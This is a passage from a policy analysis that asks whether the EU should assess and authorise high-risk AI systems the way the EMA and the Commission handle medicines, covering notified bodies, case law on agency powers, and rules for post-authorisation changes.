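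When a notified body does assess an AI system, Annex VII of the AI Act lets it examine the technical file and the provider's quality management, obtain the training and test data, and demand further tests or run its own. As a last resort, it can inspect the trained model. The EMA's assessors, by comparison, mostly work from studies the drug company has run.

The two regimes differ more in who assesses the product. The provider of a biometric system can normally choose any suitable notified body and pays it. Companies also pay for EMA assessments, but they cannot choose the rapporteurs who lead them. A single notified body assesses the biometric system, with no second team that might disagree, and the law does not require it to publish its reasoning.

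The one exception is biometric systems that need an outside check and will be used by the police or by immigration or asylum authorities. For these, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. EU law therefore already provides for public assessors of AI before use in one of the most sensitive areas, and advocates of public assessment should make more of this.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, also gives the EU level a role before sale. It added Article 75(1e) to the AI Act, which makes the AI Office responsible for the outside checks of the high-risk systems it supervises. This is less of a step towards an EMA for AI than it sounds, because under the same paragraph the Commission "shall entrust" the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. The next words, "in which case", seem to be left over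 from a version in which delegation was optional.

Very few systems meet the conditions. Three kinds qualify:

- biometric systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from its own corporate group;
- biometric systems inside a very large online platform or search engine;
- Annex I products inside such a platform or search engine, if their own sector's law calls for an outside check.

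Biometric systems no longer qualify if the provider relies on harmonised standards. Of the examples in the previous section, only the skin-cancer checker embedded in a search engine is likely to qualify, and only if it counts as a medical device of more than minimal risk. The model maker's CV tool comes under the AI Office, but its provider does the check itself. The specialist firm's face recognition system may need an outside check but does not come under the AI Office. There may be only a handful of qualifying systems in the EU.

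Article 75(1e) makes one improvement, which is that the provider can apparently no longer shop around for a lenient assessor. The provider applies to the Commission, which entrusts the work to a notified body and can withdraw the task at once if the body performs badly. The provider still pays the body directly, however.

### The lesson of medical devices

Private bodies have certified medical devices in the EU since the 1990s, so devices are the best available test of how commercial assessment works.

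In the most notorious failure, the French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. French inspectors discovered this in 2010. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system and visited the company repeatedly, but it had announced its visits in advance. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, although they had to act if they saw signs of a problem.

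PIP is weaker evidence against commercial assessment than is often claimed, because the company committed fraud in its factory, and a public agency that had approved the original gel might have missed it too. A better test of the assessment itself came in 2012, when reporters for the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a hip implant that did not exist. Its design had the same kind of flaw as an implant that had recently been recalled, yet at least one notified body was prepared to certify it. If a manufacturer can approach several notified bodies, a flawed product only has to get past the least careful one.

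The EU responded with a stricter device law in 2017, which requires surprise audits, better clinical evidence and tougher checks on notified bodies. This caused delays, because there were too few notified bodies under the new rules and many manufacturers were not ready. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, because hospitals risked losing products they needed. Notified bodies have reported in the Commission's surveys that a certificate commonly takes more than a year, so the commercial route is not obviously faster than the EMA.

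In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the device rules again. The trade article *EMA Management Board Welcomes Political Agreement on New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation* lists the new tasks for the EMA: expert panels, computer systems for tracking supply disruptions, and support for national authorities, but not certification. Despite the trouble the system has caused, the Commission prefers to add public expertise around the notified bodies and let them keep issuing the certificates.

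The expert panels used for medical devices are worth copying. For certain high-risk implants and some devices that deliver medicines, the notified body has to submit its assessment of the clinical evidence to an independent panel. The panel can publish an opinion, and a notified body that departs from it has to explain why. An AI regulator could set up similar panels for biometric systems at modest cost, so that a company would still issue the certificate but outside experts would first review its assessment.

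The capacity problem may also recur with AI. Notified bodies that already work under product laws can assess the AI in those products for a transitional period, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, six months before the high-risk rules for products begin to apply. The European Parliament and Council tried to simplify designation with a single application covering several laws, but the bodies still need staff who understand machine learning.

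### Is there anything to assess?

A better assessor is of little use without good evidence. The EMA could ask the precise question of whether Kisunla slows decline in a defined group of patients by enough to justify the risks. The trial helped answer it because researchers gave the drug to some patients and not to others, and measured both groups on the same scale.

A CV-screening tool is harder to test than a drug, partly because its results can depend on the setting. The same software may rank nurses in Lisbon and warehouse workers in Gdańsk, and may treat women fairly in one job and unfairly in the other. Outcome data are also incomplete. An employer can see how well the people it hired perform but never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done, whereas researchers in a drug trial follow the placebo group as well.

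Employers in a trial could get round the second difficulty by interviewing a random sample of the applicants whom the tool had rejected, without telling the interviewers which applicants those were. The regulator could then see whether many of them were strong candidates, and whether strong candidates from one group appeared in the sample more often than those from others. The interviews would cost far less than a trial with 1,736 Alzheimer's patients and 18 months of treatment.

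The hardest problem is deciding what counts as harm to people's rights. Suppose a credit scorer assesses two groups of 1,000 applicants each, and 100 people in group A and 200 in group B would default on a loan. The scorer works equally well for both groups, in that it flags 80% of the people who would default and wrongly flags 10% of those who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters flagged | 80 | 160 |
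| Good payers flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Share of flagged people who would have repaid | 53% | 33% |

The scorer is fair by one standard, because a good payer has the same 10% chance of being wrongly refused in either group. It is unfair by another, because a refusal is much more likely to be a mistake if the applicant belongs to group A. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that this kind of conflict is unavoidable unless the groups have the same rate of default or the scorer predicts perfectly. More data will not resolve it, so somebody has to choose which standard the law requires.

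Harmonised standards could settle some of these questions once they exist, but it is debatable whether technical standards bodies should decide what counts as discrimination. A public regulator would at least have to give its reasons in public.

AI systems can still be assessed before they are sold. The evidence on drugs is less conclusive than the comparison suggests. The CHMP has to judge how many points on a memory scale are worth a given risk of bleeding in the brain, because no trial can settle that. And the tests for some AI systems are already good. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a public body, runs companies' face recognition software on its own collections of photographs. This goes further than the EMA, which does not run its own trials. In 2019 the institute reported that, for many products, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common in some demographic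 groups than in others.

The AI Act also contains the beginnings of a trial system. Providers can test high-risk systems in real conditions before sale, under a plan submitted to a market surveillance authority and normally with the consent of the people involved. Since July 2026 this option has also covered AI in many Annex I products, and the AI Office can set up an EU-level sandbox (a supervised testing programme) for the systems it supervises. Article 4a lets providers use sensitive data to look for bias under strict safeguards. They need data on ethnic origin, for example, to check whether a tool disadvantages an ethnic minority. But real-world testing is optional, whereas a company that wants to sell a new drug generally has to run trials.

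Under a recent change, small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger ones can submit simplified technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept. This is a sensible way to reduce paperwork for a ten-person firm, but less so if the firm sells software that screens millions of people.

### The argument over prior approval

The American lawyer Andrew Tutt made the best-known case for approval before sale in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He argues that courts act only after harm has occurred, and struggle when nobody can trace it to a particular person's decision. Tutt also compares complex algorithms to drugs, since experts may know that one works without being able to explain exactly how. His proposed agency would sort algorithms by type, set standards for their design and performance, and require approval before sale only for the most opaque and dangerous. The proposal is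 therefore much closer to an EMA for a short list of systems than to one for all software.

Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale go further in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They would treat high-risk AI as unlawful until its developer had shown it to be, among other things, secure, accurate, non-discriminatory and correctable. They regard the AI Act as a first step towards licensing, but want it to cover more and to make the justification more transparent.

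Supporters' best argument for requiring approval before sale is that it puts the burden of proof on the provider, which has the information. A rejected job applicant rarely knows that software played a part, and cannot inspect it or compare the result with those of other applicants. The provider could inspect the software and compare results, but has little reason to look hard for faults. The AI Act's self-assessment also requires the provider to produce evidence, but no independent body has to find it convincing.

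*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the American drug regulator, and Carson Ezell, raises careful doubts about applying drug-style approval to AI. It defines approval regulation as a minimum set of required experiments combined with a licence that depends on the results. An AI regulator that issued licences without requiring experiments would copy only the less useful part of drug regulation.

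Carpenter and Ezell think approval before sale is a poor fit for the most advanced general-purpose models in several ways. It is hard to say what the "product" is, and nobody can sensibly estimate how likely some of the harms are. Risks can spread beyond the people who use the model, and many companies and users shape what it does. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval permanently, since better testing methods could make it more workable.

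These objections are weaker when the product is a hiring tool or a face recognition system. Such a system has a stated purpose, and its most likely harms, such as discrimination or a false match, are familiar and at least partly measurable. Responsibility is still spread over several companies, because a small firm may build its hiring tool on a model it cannot inspect. The AI Act therefore requires the model's supplier to agree in writing to provide the necessary information and technical access. The 2026 changes clarify that releasing a general-purpose model under an open-source licence does not exempt its supplier from this duty. Defining the product is still a problem, because software changes after approval far more often than drugs do.

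Requiring approval also delays products, and the harm this does depends on the use. People can die if a drug is delayed by a year, and the same may be true of software that detects cancer. If a faster way of sorting CVs is delayed by a year, employers mostly lose some time, since people can read CVs. Approval is therefore easier to justify for hiring and credit than for medical AI, although medical AI looks more like a drug. The case for approving hiring software before sale is weaker if human recruiters are even more biased than the software. A regulator should compare a tool with current practice as well as with an ideal, as many drug trials compare a new medicine with an existing one.

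Approval could also give users false confidence. An employer might stop checking its hiring software for bias because an EU agency had approved it. The EMA reduces this problem by approving medicines for particular groups of patients and attaching conditions, and an AI regulator could do the same. It might approve a CV-screening tool for certain kinds of job and certain languages, on condition that employers interview some of the rejected applicants and report the results.

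Biometric identification is the obvious first entry on a central list, and it also has the best tests of any use. Changing "shall entrust" to "may entrust" in Article 75(1e) would allow the AI Office to assess systems itself, using assessors from national authorities. Because the provision covers so few systems, the EU would also have to extend it to all remote biometric identification for private use. Two teams from different countries should assess each system, and the Office should publish their report.

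Licensing of hiring and credit tools should wait until the regulator has decided what providers must prove. It could start by requiring a trial for any tool that screens very large numbers of people, and by publishing the results. If providers cannot design trials that distinguish fair tools from unfair ones, a licence would be little evidence that a tool is fair, and the EU should focus instead on supervision after sale.

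## Deciding who signs the authorisation

The EMA assesses medicines but does not authorise them. It gives an opinion, the member states vote, and the European Commission takes the binding decision. Most high-risk AI systems reach the market without such a decision, because the provider signs its own declaration of conformity. If the EU wanted a public authority to sign instead, it could not simply give that power to a new agency, because the EU's Court of Justice limits what agencies may decide.

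### From the EMA's opinion to the Commission's decision

The Commission bases its decision on the CHMP's assessment report, according to *Our Involvement in the CHMP*, a page by the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, one of Germany's two medicines agencies. The Commission drafts a decision and submits it to a standing committee of officials from the member states. A qualified majority on the committee requires at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

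- If a qualified majority supports the draft, the Commission must adopt it.
- If a qualified majority opposes the draft, the Commission has to change it or take it to an Appeal Committee, where the governments vote again.
- If neither side has a qualified majority, the result is "no opinion". For medicines, the Commission then needs the Appeal Committee too, but a second "no opinion" leaves the choice to the Commission.

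The Commission can depart from the EMA's opinion if it explains in detail why, and it can send an opinion back for further work. The new medicines regulation keeps both powers.

The Commission very rarely departs from an opinion, though there seems to be no published figure for how often. The best-known case is Orphacol, a French company's drug for a rare liver disorder. The Commission refused it in 2012 against the advice of both the CHMP and the member states' committee, and defended the decision in Citeline's *European Commission defends non-approval of orphan drug amid claims of "favouritism"*. The dispute was mostly legal, over whether the company could rely on published evidence instead of its own trials. The EU's General Court annulled the refusal in 2013, and the Commission authorised the drug that year.

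The Commission has more often asked the EMA to reconsider. In January 2024 the CHMP confirmed its advice against renewing the authorisation of Translarna, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease. The Commission returned the opinion, the CHMP repeated it, and the authorisation ended in March 2025. Patients kept access to the drug for more than a year, although the EMA thought it had not been shown to work.

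Something similar happened to lecanemab, which, like Kisunla, treats early Alzheimer's disease. The CHMP rejected it in July 2024 but re-examined it and backed it by a majority on 14 November. The Commission normally has 67 days to act on a positive opinion (Alzheimer Europe, *European Commission asks the EMA to consider new safety information on lecanemab*, 2025), but in January it asked the CHMP to look at new safety information. It also questioned whether the measures to limit the drug's risks were clear enough to follow (Alzheimer Europe, *European Medicines Agency reaffirms positive opinion on lecanemab to European Commission*).

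The CHMP reaffirmed its opinion, this time by consensus. In *Marketing authorisation for lecanemab for the treatment of early Alzheimer’s disease* (2025), a letter to the health commissioner, Alzheimer Europe protested against the continuing delay. The member states' committee had reached "no opinion" on 21 March 2025, and the Appeal Committee later did the same, as ADI's *European Commission appeals board unable to reach verdict on lecanemab* (2025) reports. The Commission authorised the drug on 15 April, 152 days after the CHMP's positive opinion.

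The EMA's view prevailed in all three cases, so the political stage changed the timing more than the result. But the stage still had a purpose. Governments disagreed about lecanemab because its benefit is small and its risks are serious, and elected governments can reasonably want a say in such a trade-off. An AI regulator would face many decisions of this kind, but five months is a long time for software, and the provider might replace the version the regulator assessed before anyone signed.

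EU law separates the opinion from the decision partly for political reasons. Governments gave up the power to keep new medicines off their markets, and the vote gives them some influence in return. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the governments' negotiating text for the new medicines regulation, describes the EMA's chief task as supplying scientific opinions so that EU institutions and member states can exercise their own powers. The split also gives a disappointed company an institution to sue, the Commission, and the court reviewing the Commission's decision can examine the EMA's opinion as well.

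### Who may advise

The Commission nearly always follows the CHMP's opinion, so the independence of the people who shape it matters a great deal. When the CHMP needs outside help, it can put questions to a scientific advisory group with standing members or to an ad hoc group. EMA says the questions usually concern how doctors would use the medicine. The best specialists in a disease have often worked for companies that make drugs for it, and two applicants whose medicines were rejected went to court over such ties.

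Pharma Mar, a Spanish company, challenged the refusal to authorise its blood cancer drug Aplidin. The General Court annulled the refusal in 2020 because of the interests of experts who had advised the CHMP. It treated a university hospital as a pharmaceutical company because part of the hospital fitted the EMA's definition of one. Germany and Estonia appealed, since such a rule could exclude many of Europe's leading doctors from serving as experts. In June 2023 the Court of Justice set the judgment aside, holding that a hospital does not become a pharmaceutical company in this way, and sent the case back to the General Court, which still had to decide it.

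The French company D & A Pharma did better in March 2024, when the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal to authorise Hopveus, the company's treatment for alcohol dependence. The EMA had consulted an ad hoc group although its own guidelines called for the standing group on psychiatry, and one of the experts had links to rival products. A company need only show that the procedure leaves a legitimate doubt about impartiality, not that the expert was biased. The Commission later withdrew its refusal of Aplidin too, and the EMA tightened its rules on competing interests.

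These rulings would make it harder to recruit experts for an AI regulator. A researcher who advises one maker of CV-screening software could not safely help assess a competitor's product, and many good AI researchers receive income, grants or computing time from the industry. But if courts followed the Pharma Mar ruling, a professor would not be disqualified merely because their university owned part of an AI company. The regulator should publish its experts' interests before they start work, so that a company has to object early instead of raising the issue for the first time in court.

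The AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts supports the AI Office and national authorities that ask for help (EPRS, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, 2026). *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) proposes merging the panel with the advisory forum, on which companies sit, because their tasks overlap and the merged body could give more rounded advice. That may be fine for general guidance, but it would be risky for individual authorisations, because the merged body would include representatives of the applicant's competitors, and D & A Pharma won its case over a single expert.

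Their suggestion for choosing outside evaluators is better. They point out that the AI Act lets the AI Office use independent experts but contains little guidance on selecting them. They recommend following NICE, the body that advises the British health service on treatments, which sets precise criteria for evidence and commissions independent reviews.

### What an agency may decide alone

The main legal limit on EU agencies comes from a dispute about scrap metal. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, let two private bodies run a scheme that evened out the price of imported scrap. Steel companies had to pay contributions, and the Italian firm Meroni refused. In 1958 the Court of Justice sided with Meroni because the High Authority had given the two bodies wide discretion and had not bound them by the rules that applied to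 its own decisions, such as the duty to give reasons.

The Court set a test that lawyers still use. An institution may delegate "clearly defined executive powers" (quoted in Mondaq, 2014) if a court can check their use against objective criteria, but it may not delegate discretion wide enough to let the other body make policy. When the EU created the EMA in 1993, a cautious lawyer would have thought that authorising medicines required such wide discretion, because someone has to decide how much risk a medicine's benefit is worth.

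The Court relaxed its approach in a case about ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. After the financial crisis, a 2012 regulation let ESMA ban or restrict short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price). The United Kingdom argued that this gave ESMA political discretion. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, recommended annulling the power because it went beyond what the EU may do to harmonise its internal market (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-270/12*, 2013). A different legal basis would have required unanimity, so a single government could have blocked the power.

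In January 2014 the Court upheld the power. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12* (2014), its press release, lists the conditions that persuaded it:

- there had to be a threat to financial markets or stability, with effects across borders;
- national authorities had to have done nothing, or not enough;
- ESMA had to consider side effects, such as harm to the liquidity of markets, and consult the EU's body for systemic risk;
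- it had to notify the national authorities and review each measure at least every three months.

The Court called the power "precisely delineated", although deciding whether a market is under threat takes a good deal of judgment. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014) highlights two other parts of the ruling that matter for AI. The legislature can give powers directly to an agency where the work needs special expertise, even though the EU treaties mention only the Commission and, in some cases, the Council. Internal market law can also include individual measures about particular products, so the EU could in principle authorise a specific face recognition system.

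The Court still applies Meroni. In June 2024 it ruled on the sale of Banco Popular, a failing Spanish bank, for one euro. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, had drawn up the plan for the bank, and the Commission had endorsed it within hours. The Court held that only the endorsement gave the plan legal effect, because deciding what happens to a failing bank involves policy choices that an institution with political responsibility must approve. Investors therefore had to sue the Commission rather than the Board. The EMA's position is similar, except that the Commission has 67 days to decide rather than about one.

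### Applying the rulings to AI

The AI Act's wording is poorly suited to an agency that decides alone. The Act requires providers to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to reduce risk until what remains is "acceptable". An agency that could refuse a hiring tool because it found the remaining risk unacceptable would have very wide discretion. Its decisions would be much easier to defend if the law set a limit on how often a system may go wrong. The table gives the likely answers for five decisions.

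| Decision by an AI agency acting alone | Meroni read strictly | After the ESMA ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Certify face recognition software against error limits fixed in law | Allowed | Allowed |
| Suspend a system briefly when national authorities have failed to act | Doubtful | Allowed, with conditions like ESMA's |
| Decide whether a hiring tool's remaining risk is "acceptable" | Not allowed | Doubtful |
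| Choose the standard of fairness that all credit scorers must meet | Not allowed | Probably not allowed |
| Decide whether police may use a new kind of biometric surveillance | Not allowed | Not allowed |

A credit scorer can be fair by one standard and unfair by another, so an agency that chose the standard would be making policy for every lender in the EU. Lawmakers could make that political choice instead, for example by requiring that no group of good payers be wrongly refused credit more than 1.25 times as often as another. The agency could then measure whether a particular scorer complied.

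There is a stricter precedent for surveillance. In 2012 the Court annulled EU rules on patrolling sea borders that the Council had adopted as an implementing measure. The rules let border guards stop and search ships, and the Court held that only the legislature could grant powers that affected people's rights so much. If the Council could not grant such powers in an implementing measure, an agency could hardly do so in a licence.

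Agencies can still make decisions that involve fundamental rights. The EU's trade mark office refused to register the title of a German comedy, *Fack Ju Göhte*, because it found the words offensive. In 2020 the Court annulled the refusal and said that freedom of expression must be considered in trade mark cases too. So an EU agency already has to consider a fundamental right when it applies a rule written by lawmakers to individual applications. An AI agency could do the same, but it would need much more precise rules than the AI Act's, because a mistake about a hiring tool affects far more people than a mistake about a film title.

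### Other ways to organise the decision

The aviation safety agency EASA issues the certificate for a new type of aircraft itself, without a vote by a committee of governments. National authorities then certify the individual planes built to that design. A manufacturer that disagrees with the agency's decision can go to its board of appeal and then to the EU courts.

EASA can act fast and alone. In March 2019, after two crashes that killed 346 people, it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX a day before the American regulator did. It took about two months longer than the Americans to let the plane fly again, because it did its own review. But EASA had originally accepted much of the American assessment of the plane, so its right to sign did not guarantee that it had examined the plane closely enough.

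For biometric systems, EASA is a better model than the EMA. Much of the assessment consists of measuring error rates, and a vote by 27 governments would add little to the agency's measurements. EASA's model fits hiring and credit systems less well. EASA applies detailed technical specifications built up over decades, and everyone agrees on the goal of preventing crashes. Nobody has written comparable specifications for a fair CV-screening tool, and people disagree about what they should require.

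AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, supervises firms rather than products. From 2028 it will directly supervise about 40 high-risk financial firms or groups that operate in several countries. Teams of AMLA staff and national officials will do the daily work, and AMLA's executive board will take the binding decisions. National authorities will continue to supervise the other firms.

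An AI version of the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) could supervise the 40 or so providers whose systems affect the most people, regardless of who developed the underlying models. Unlike the AI Act's same-developer rule, this would treat a model's developer and a smaller competitor alike if both had enough users. It would also suit companies that update their software every week, since they would not need to submit a new application each time. However, AMLA does not approve products before sale, so copying it would leave self-assessment in place. A small firm with a dangerous product might also never be selected for supervision. AMLA has no record of direct supervision yet.

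Data protection law leaves the decision with a national authority, under an arrangement lawyers call the one-stop shop. If a company operates in several EU countries, the authority where it has its main establishment leads the case, and the others can object to its draft decision. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, made up of the national authorities and the EU's own data protection supervisor, makes a binding decision on the dispute.

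The arrangement needs no new agency, and it gives the company one main regulator. Its weakness is that Ireland leads so many of the cases against large technology companies. In December 2020 the Irish authority proposed fining WhatsApp at most €50 million. The Board intervened, and the final fine in 2021 was €225 million, but this correction came only at the end of a long investigation that the Irish authority had controlled. A regulation adopted in 2025 sets deadlines for such cases.

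The AI Act gives its AI Board less power than the Data Protection Board has. Novelli and colleagues point out that the AI Board cannot overturn a national authority's decision or settle a dispute between authorities. They worry most about remote biometric identification in countries where democracy is in decline, since a government might use it against protesters and its own regulator might not object. That is a strong argument for giving the AI Board, or some other EU body, a power like the Data Protection Board's. Without such a power, a one-stop shop for AI would let the most lenient authority decide for everyone.

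Scale is also a practical problem. Micklitz and Sartor (2024), in *Compliance and enforcement in the AIA through AI*, count on communication among hundreds of national authorities and suggest using AI to manage it. Software could route files and spot similar cases, but it would not help two authorities resolve a disagreement about whether a tool discriminates.

Scholars often sort these designs into central and national ones. *Enforcement Design Patterns in EU Law* (Söderlund and Larsson, 2024) describes a general shift in EU law from enforcement by member states towards shared or central enforcement, and examines the AI Act as a case of both patterns. *The Decentralisation of EU Digital Regulation* (Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello) maps how member states apply four digital laws, including the AI Act, and finds the boundary between central and national enforcement much less clear than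 lawyers usually admit. Medicines law supports this finding, since national experts and governments play a large part in its "centralised" procedure.

### The AI Office and political pressure

The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it does not face the delegation problem. It prepares decisions, and the Commission takes them. A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI* notes that the Commission can investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrections and impose fines. These powers are unusual for the Commission, which enforces few laws directly other than competition law and the newer rules for digital platforms.

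The Commission must now entrust the outside checks of certain AI systems to notified bodies, and this recent change may make Meroni relevant again. A provider refused a certificate could argue that a private body had used wide discretion on the Commission's behalf, much as the scrap-metal bodies did. The Commission would answer that it can withdraw the task and that the legislature, not the Commission, chose this arrangement. Its position would probably be stronger once detailed standards exist.

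Zenner and Koomen raise a larger worry, that trade talks with the United States will influence enforcement. In September 2025, according to press reports, the EU's trade commissioner objected to the timing of a competition fine on Google, and the Commission held it back. A few days later it fined the company €2.95 billion, and President Trump threatened retaliation. The episode is evidence both for and against the worry, because trade policy interfered with the procedure but the Commission still imposed a very large fine.

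An independent agency would be under less direct pressure, but not free of it. Governments are represented on most agencies' management boards, and the EU's budget authorities can restrict the funding of an agency they dislike. Transparency may matter more than formal independence. When the EMA publishes an opinion and the Commission then delays or departs from it, outsiders can tell, as patients' groups could with lecanemab. At the AI Office, the same department assesses the company and drafts the decision. If officials softened a finding to protect a trade deal, outsiders might have no earlier document to compare it with.

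Novelli and colleagues warn that the AI Office's advice to the Commission is opaque, and that the rules on access to documents let EU institutions withhold them to protect a company's commercial interests. They compare three designs for the EU level: keeping AI work inside the Commission, giving it to an agency, or combining a Commission department with one or more agencies. They expect the combination to be the most robust.

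They also suggest turning the AI Office into an agency with its own legal identity, like the EMA or the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). It would be freer from the Commission's political agenda and could issue binding decisions, subject to appeal. EASA would have been a better example, because the EMA and EFSA mostly give opinions and leave the main authorisations to the Commission.

The article describes the risk that an agency might pursue policies that conflict with the Commission's, or become cut off from the other EU institutions. The agency might also limit its workload by declaring that it handles only "pure AI" and not AI built into other products. The article proposes regular evaluations and a Commission unit that partly duplicates the agency's work, so that somebody at the Commission can understand and challenge it. The duplication would cost money and tie up scarce experts,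 but the Commission would need some of it anyway if it had to be able to explain the decisions it signed.

### Dividing the signature

The EU could have different bodies sign different kinds of decision, as its chemicals law already does. The European Chemicals Agency decides by itself whether a company must do further tests on a substance, if the member states' experts agree unanimously. The Commission decides whether a company may keep using one of the most dangerous substances, because that means weighing economic benefits against risks to health.

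The EU could divide the authorisation of AI systems in the same way. An agency would sign certificates for remote biometric identification by private users, applying error limits set by lawmakers. For hiring and credit tools, if the EU licensed them, the agency would publish an opinion and the Commission would sign. The Commission would have to give detailed reasons for any departure from that opinion, as it must for medicines. Applicants and the people whom the tools assess could then see whether a refusal or approval was based on the evidence.

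Creating an agency would take years. In the meantime, the Commission could set up a committee of assessors from national authorities, and the AI Office could publish the committee's opinion before the Commission decides on a system. Because the Commission would still take every decision, the arrangement would raise no serious question under Meroni.

The member states' vote is the part of the medicines procedure least worth copying for individual AI systems. Member states voted twice on lecanemab without reaching a majority for or against authorising it. Under EU law's lighter advisory procedure, the Commission must take account of the committee's view but can act without its approval. Governments could keep their full vote for setting the EU's error limits and fairness standards, where they have real policy disagreements, and use the advisory procedure for each company's application.

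## Handling changes after authorisation

Drug companies keep changing medicines that are already on sale. They move production to another factory, lengthen the shelf life, add a warning, or show that the drug treats a second disease. EU law calls each of these changes a variation, and the riskier the change, the more the company has to do before making it. The AI Act has a cruder rule for high-risk systems. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, while for most other changes the provider only has to update its records.

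### How a medicine may change

Variations come in three types. The time limits below are from EMA's guide for companies, *European Medicines Agency post-authorisation procedural advice for users of the centralised procedure* (2026).

| Type | Example | What the company does | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IA (minor) | New company address | Makes the change, then reports it | Report within 12 months, or at once for some changes |
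| IB (moderate) | Different shelf life | Notifies the EMA and waits | 30 days |
| II (major) | Treating a new disease | Applies with supporting data | 60 days as standard, 30 if urgent, 90 for new uses |

The limits exclude the time companies spend answering questions. For a major variation this is normally a month, and the committee then takes another 30 to 60 days to assess the answers. A standard case with one round of questions therefore lasts four or five months. The assessment is lighter than for a new medicine, because the co-rapporteur usually takes part only if the company wants a new or modified use. A few changes, such as a new strength or a switch from tablets to injections, count as "extensions" and need an application more like the original one.

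If no rule classifies a change, it is Type IB by default, so the company notifies the EMA and waits 30 days before making it. This default is sensible because the EMA can review the change before it reaches patients and require a full application if the change is major.

The European Commission's decision matters less for variations than for new medicines. A company must wait for the Commission to amend the authorisation before adding a use, a dose or a contraindication (a group of patients who must not take the drug). It can make most other major changes once the EMA has given a favourable opinion and checked any translations, and the Commission updates the authorisation within a year. In an emergency, a company can restrict the use of its medicine immediately, and then has 15 days to apply for the variation.

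The EU recently revised this system because companies were submitting more and more variations. According to EMA's *Guidance on the application of the revised variations framework*, the new regulation has applied since January 2025 and the detailed guidelines since 15 January 2026. *European Commission Publishes New Variation Guidelines for Medicines* (Roussanov and Gonzalez-Lamuno, 2025) describes one new rule that is relevant to AI. A company that makes the same moderate or major change to several of its medicines must now submit it as one application. Different companies can also share an assessment if the regulator agrees.

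EMA's *New variations guidelines to streamline lifecycle management of medicines* (2025) also promises companies more guidance on change protocols, which let them agree a change in advance. The company describes the change it plans, such as moving production to a second factory, the tests it will run and the results that would count as success. The EMA assesses this protocol. When the company later makes the change, it can use a quicker procedure than it would otherwise need, but only if it passes the tests.

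A protocol settles what evidence will justify a change before anyone knows the results, so the company cannot choose only the tests that make its product look good. But drug companies use protocols for manufacturing changes, where they can measure whether a new factory makes the same substance as the old one. They cannot use one to add a new disease to a drug's approved uses.

### The yearly flu vaccine

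Flu vaccines are the closest thing in medicine to regularly updated software. The virus keeps changing, so manufacturers replace the strains in their vaccines almost every year. WHO's *Recommendations for influenza vaccine composition for the 2026-2027 northern hemisphere season* (2026) started the latest round of updates, and EMA's *EU recommendations for 2026/2027 seasonal flu vaccine composition* (2026) gives the European dates.

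| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 February 2026 | The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends strains |
| March 2026 | The CHMP endorses the EU's recommendations |
| 5 and 21 May 2026 | The EMA amends them |
| 15 June 2026 | Recommended deadline for manufacturers' applications |
| Within two months of a positive opinion | The Commission amends each authorisation |
| Autumn 2026 | Vaccination begins |

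Adding a new strain to an influenza vaccine counts as a major variation, but it has its own fast procedure. This procedure had two steps from 1998 to 2013. Under the amended law it has one, during which the agency can ask for more data. When the EMA consulted on new guidance in 2014, the manufacturers' association Vaccines Europe complained that the draft seemed to bring back the two steps, according to the EMA's published summary of the comments. The consultation led to the EMA's *Guideline on influenza vaccines* (2015). At about the same time, the EMA stopped requiring a small clinical trial of each year's vaccine, because the trials revealed little, and relied more on safety surveillance.

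Regulators can be this relaxed because the manufacturer changes only one ingredient and keeps the same process, and decades of experience show what normally happens after such a change. A public body also chooses the new strains, so no company can use the update to make a change that suits its own business.

Retraining a hiring tool on last year's job applications is a similar change, since its purpose is to keep up with a changing world. Replacing the general-purpose model beneath the tool is more like changing how the whole vaccine is made. The flu timetable is not especially fast either, since manufacturers had 15 weeks between the WHO's announcement and the application deadline, and they knew months ahead when the announcement would come. An AI regulator could likewise set fixed dates for routine updates, which would help it plan its assessors' work.

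### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. After such a change, the provider must repeat the conformity assessment, even if only existing customers will use the modified system.

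Article 43(4) adds an exemption for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The provider must also document how the system will keep meeting the Act's requirements as it changes. This is quite close to a change protocol for medicines.

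The two provisions are hard to reconcile. The exemption covers only systems that continue to learn, but the definition already excludes any planned change to any system. Many hiring tools do not learn in use, but their developers retrain them and release a new version every few months. A provider could argue that such updates are exempt because it planned them, while a strict regulator could reply that lawmakers would not have written a separate exemption if the definition were that wide. The guidelines on substantial modification that the Act requires the Commission to issue would be a good place to settle this.

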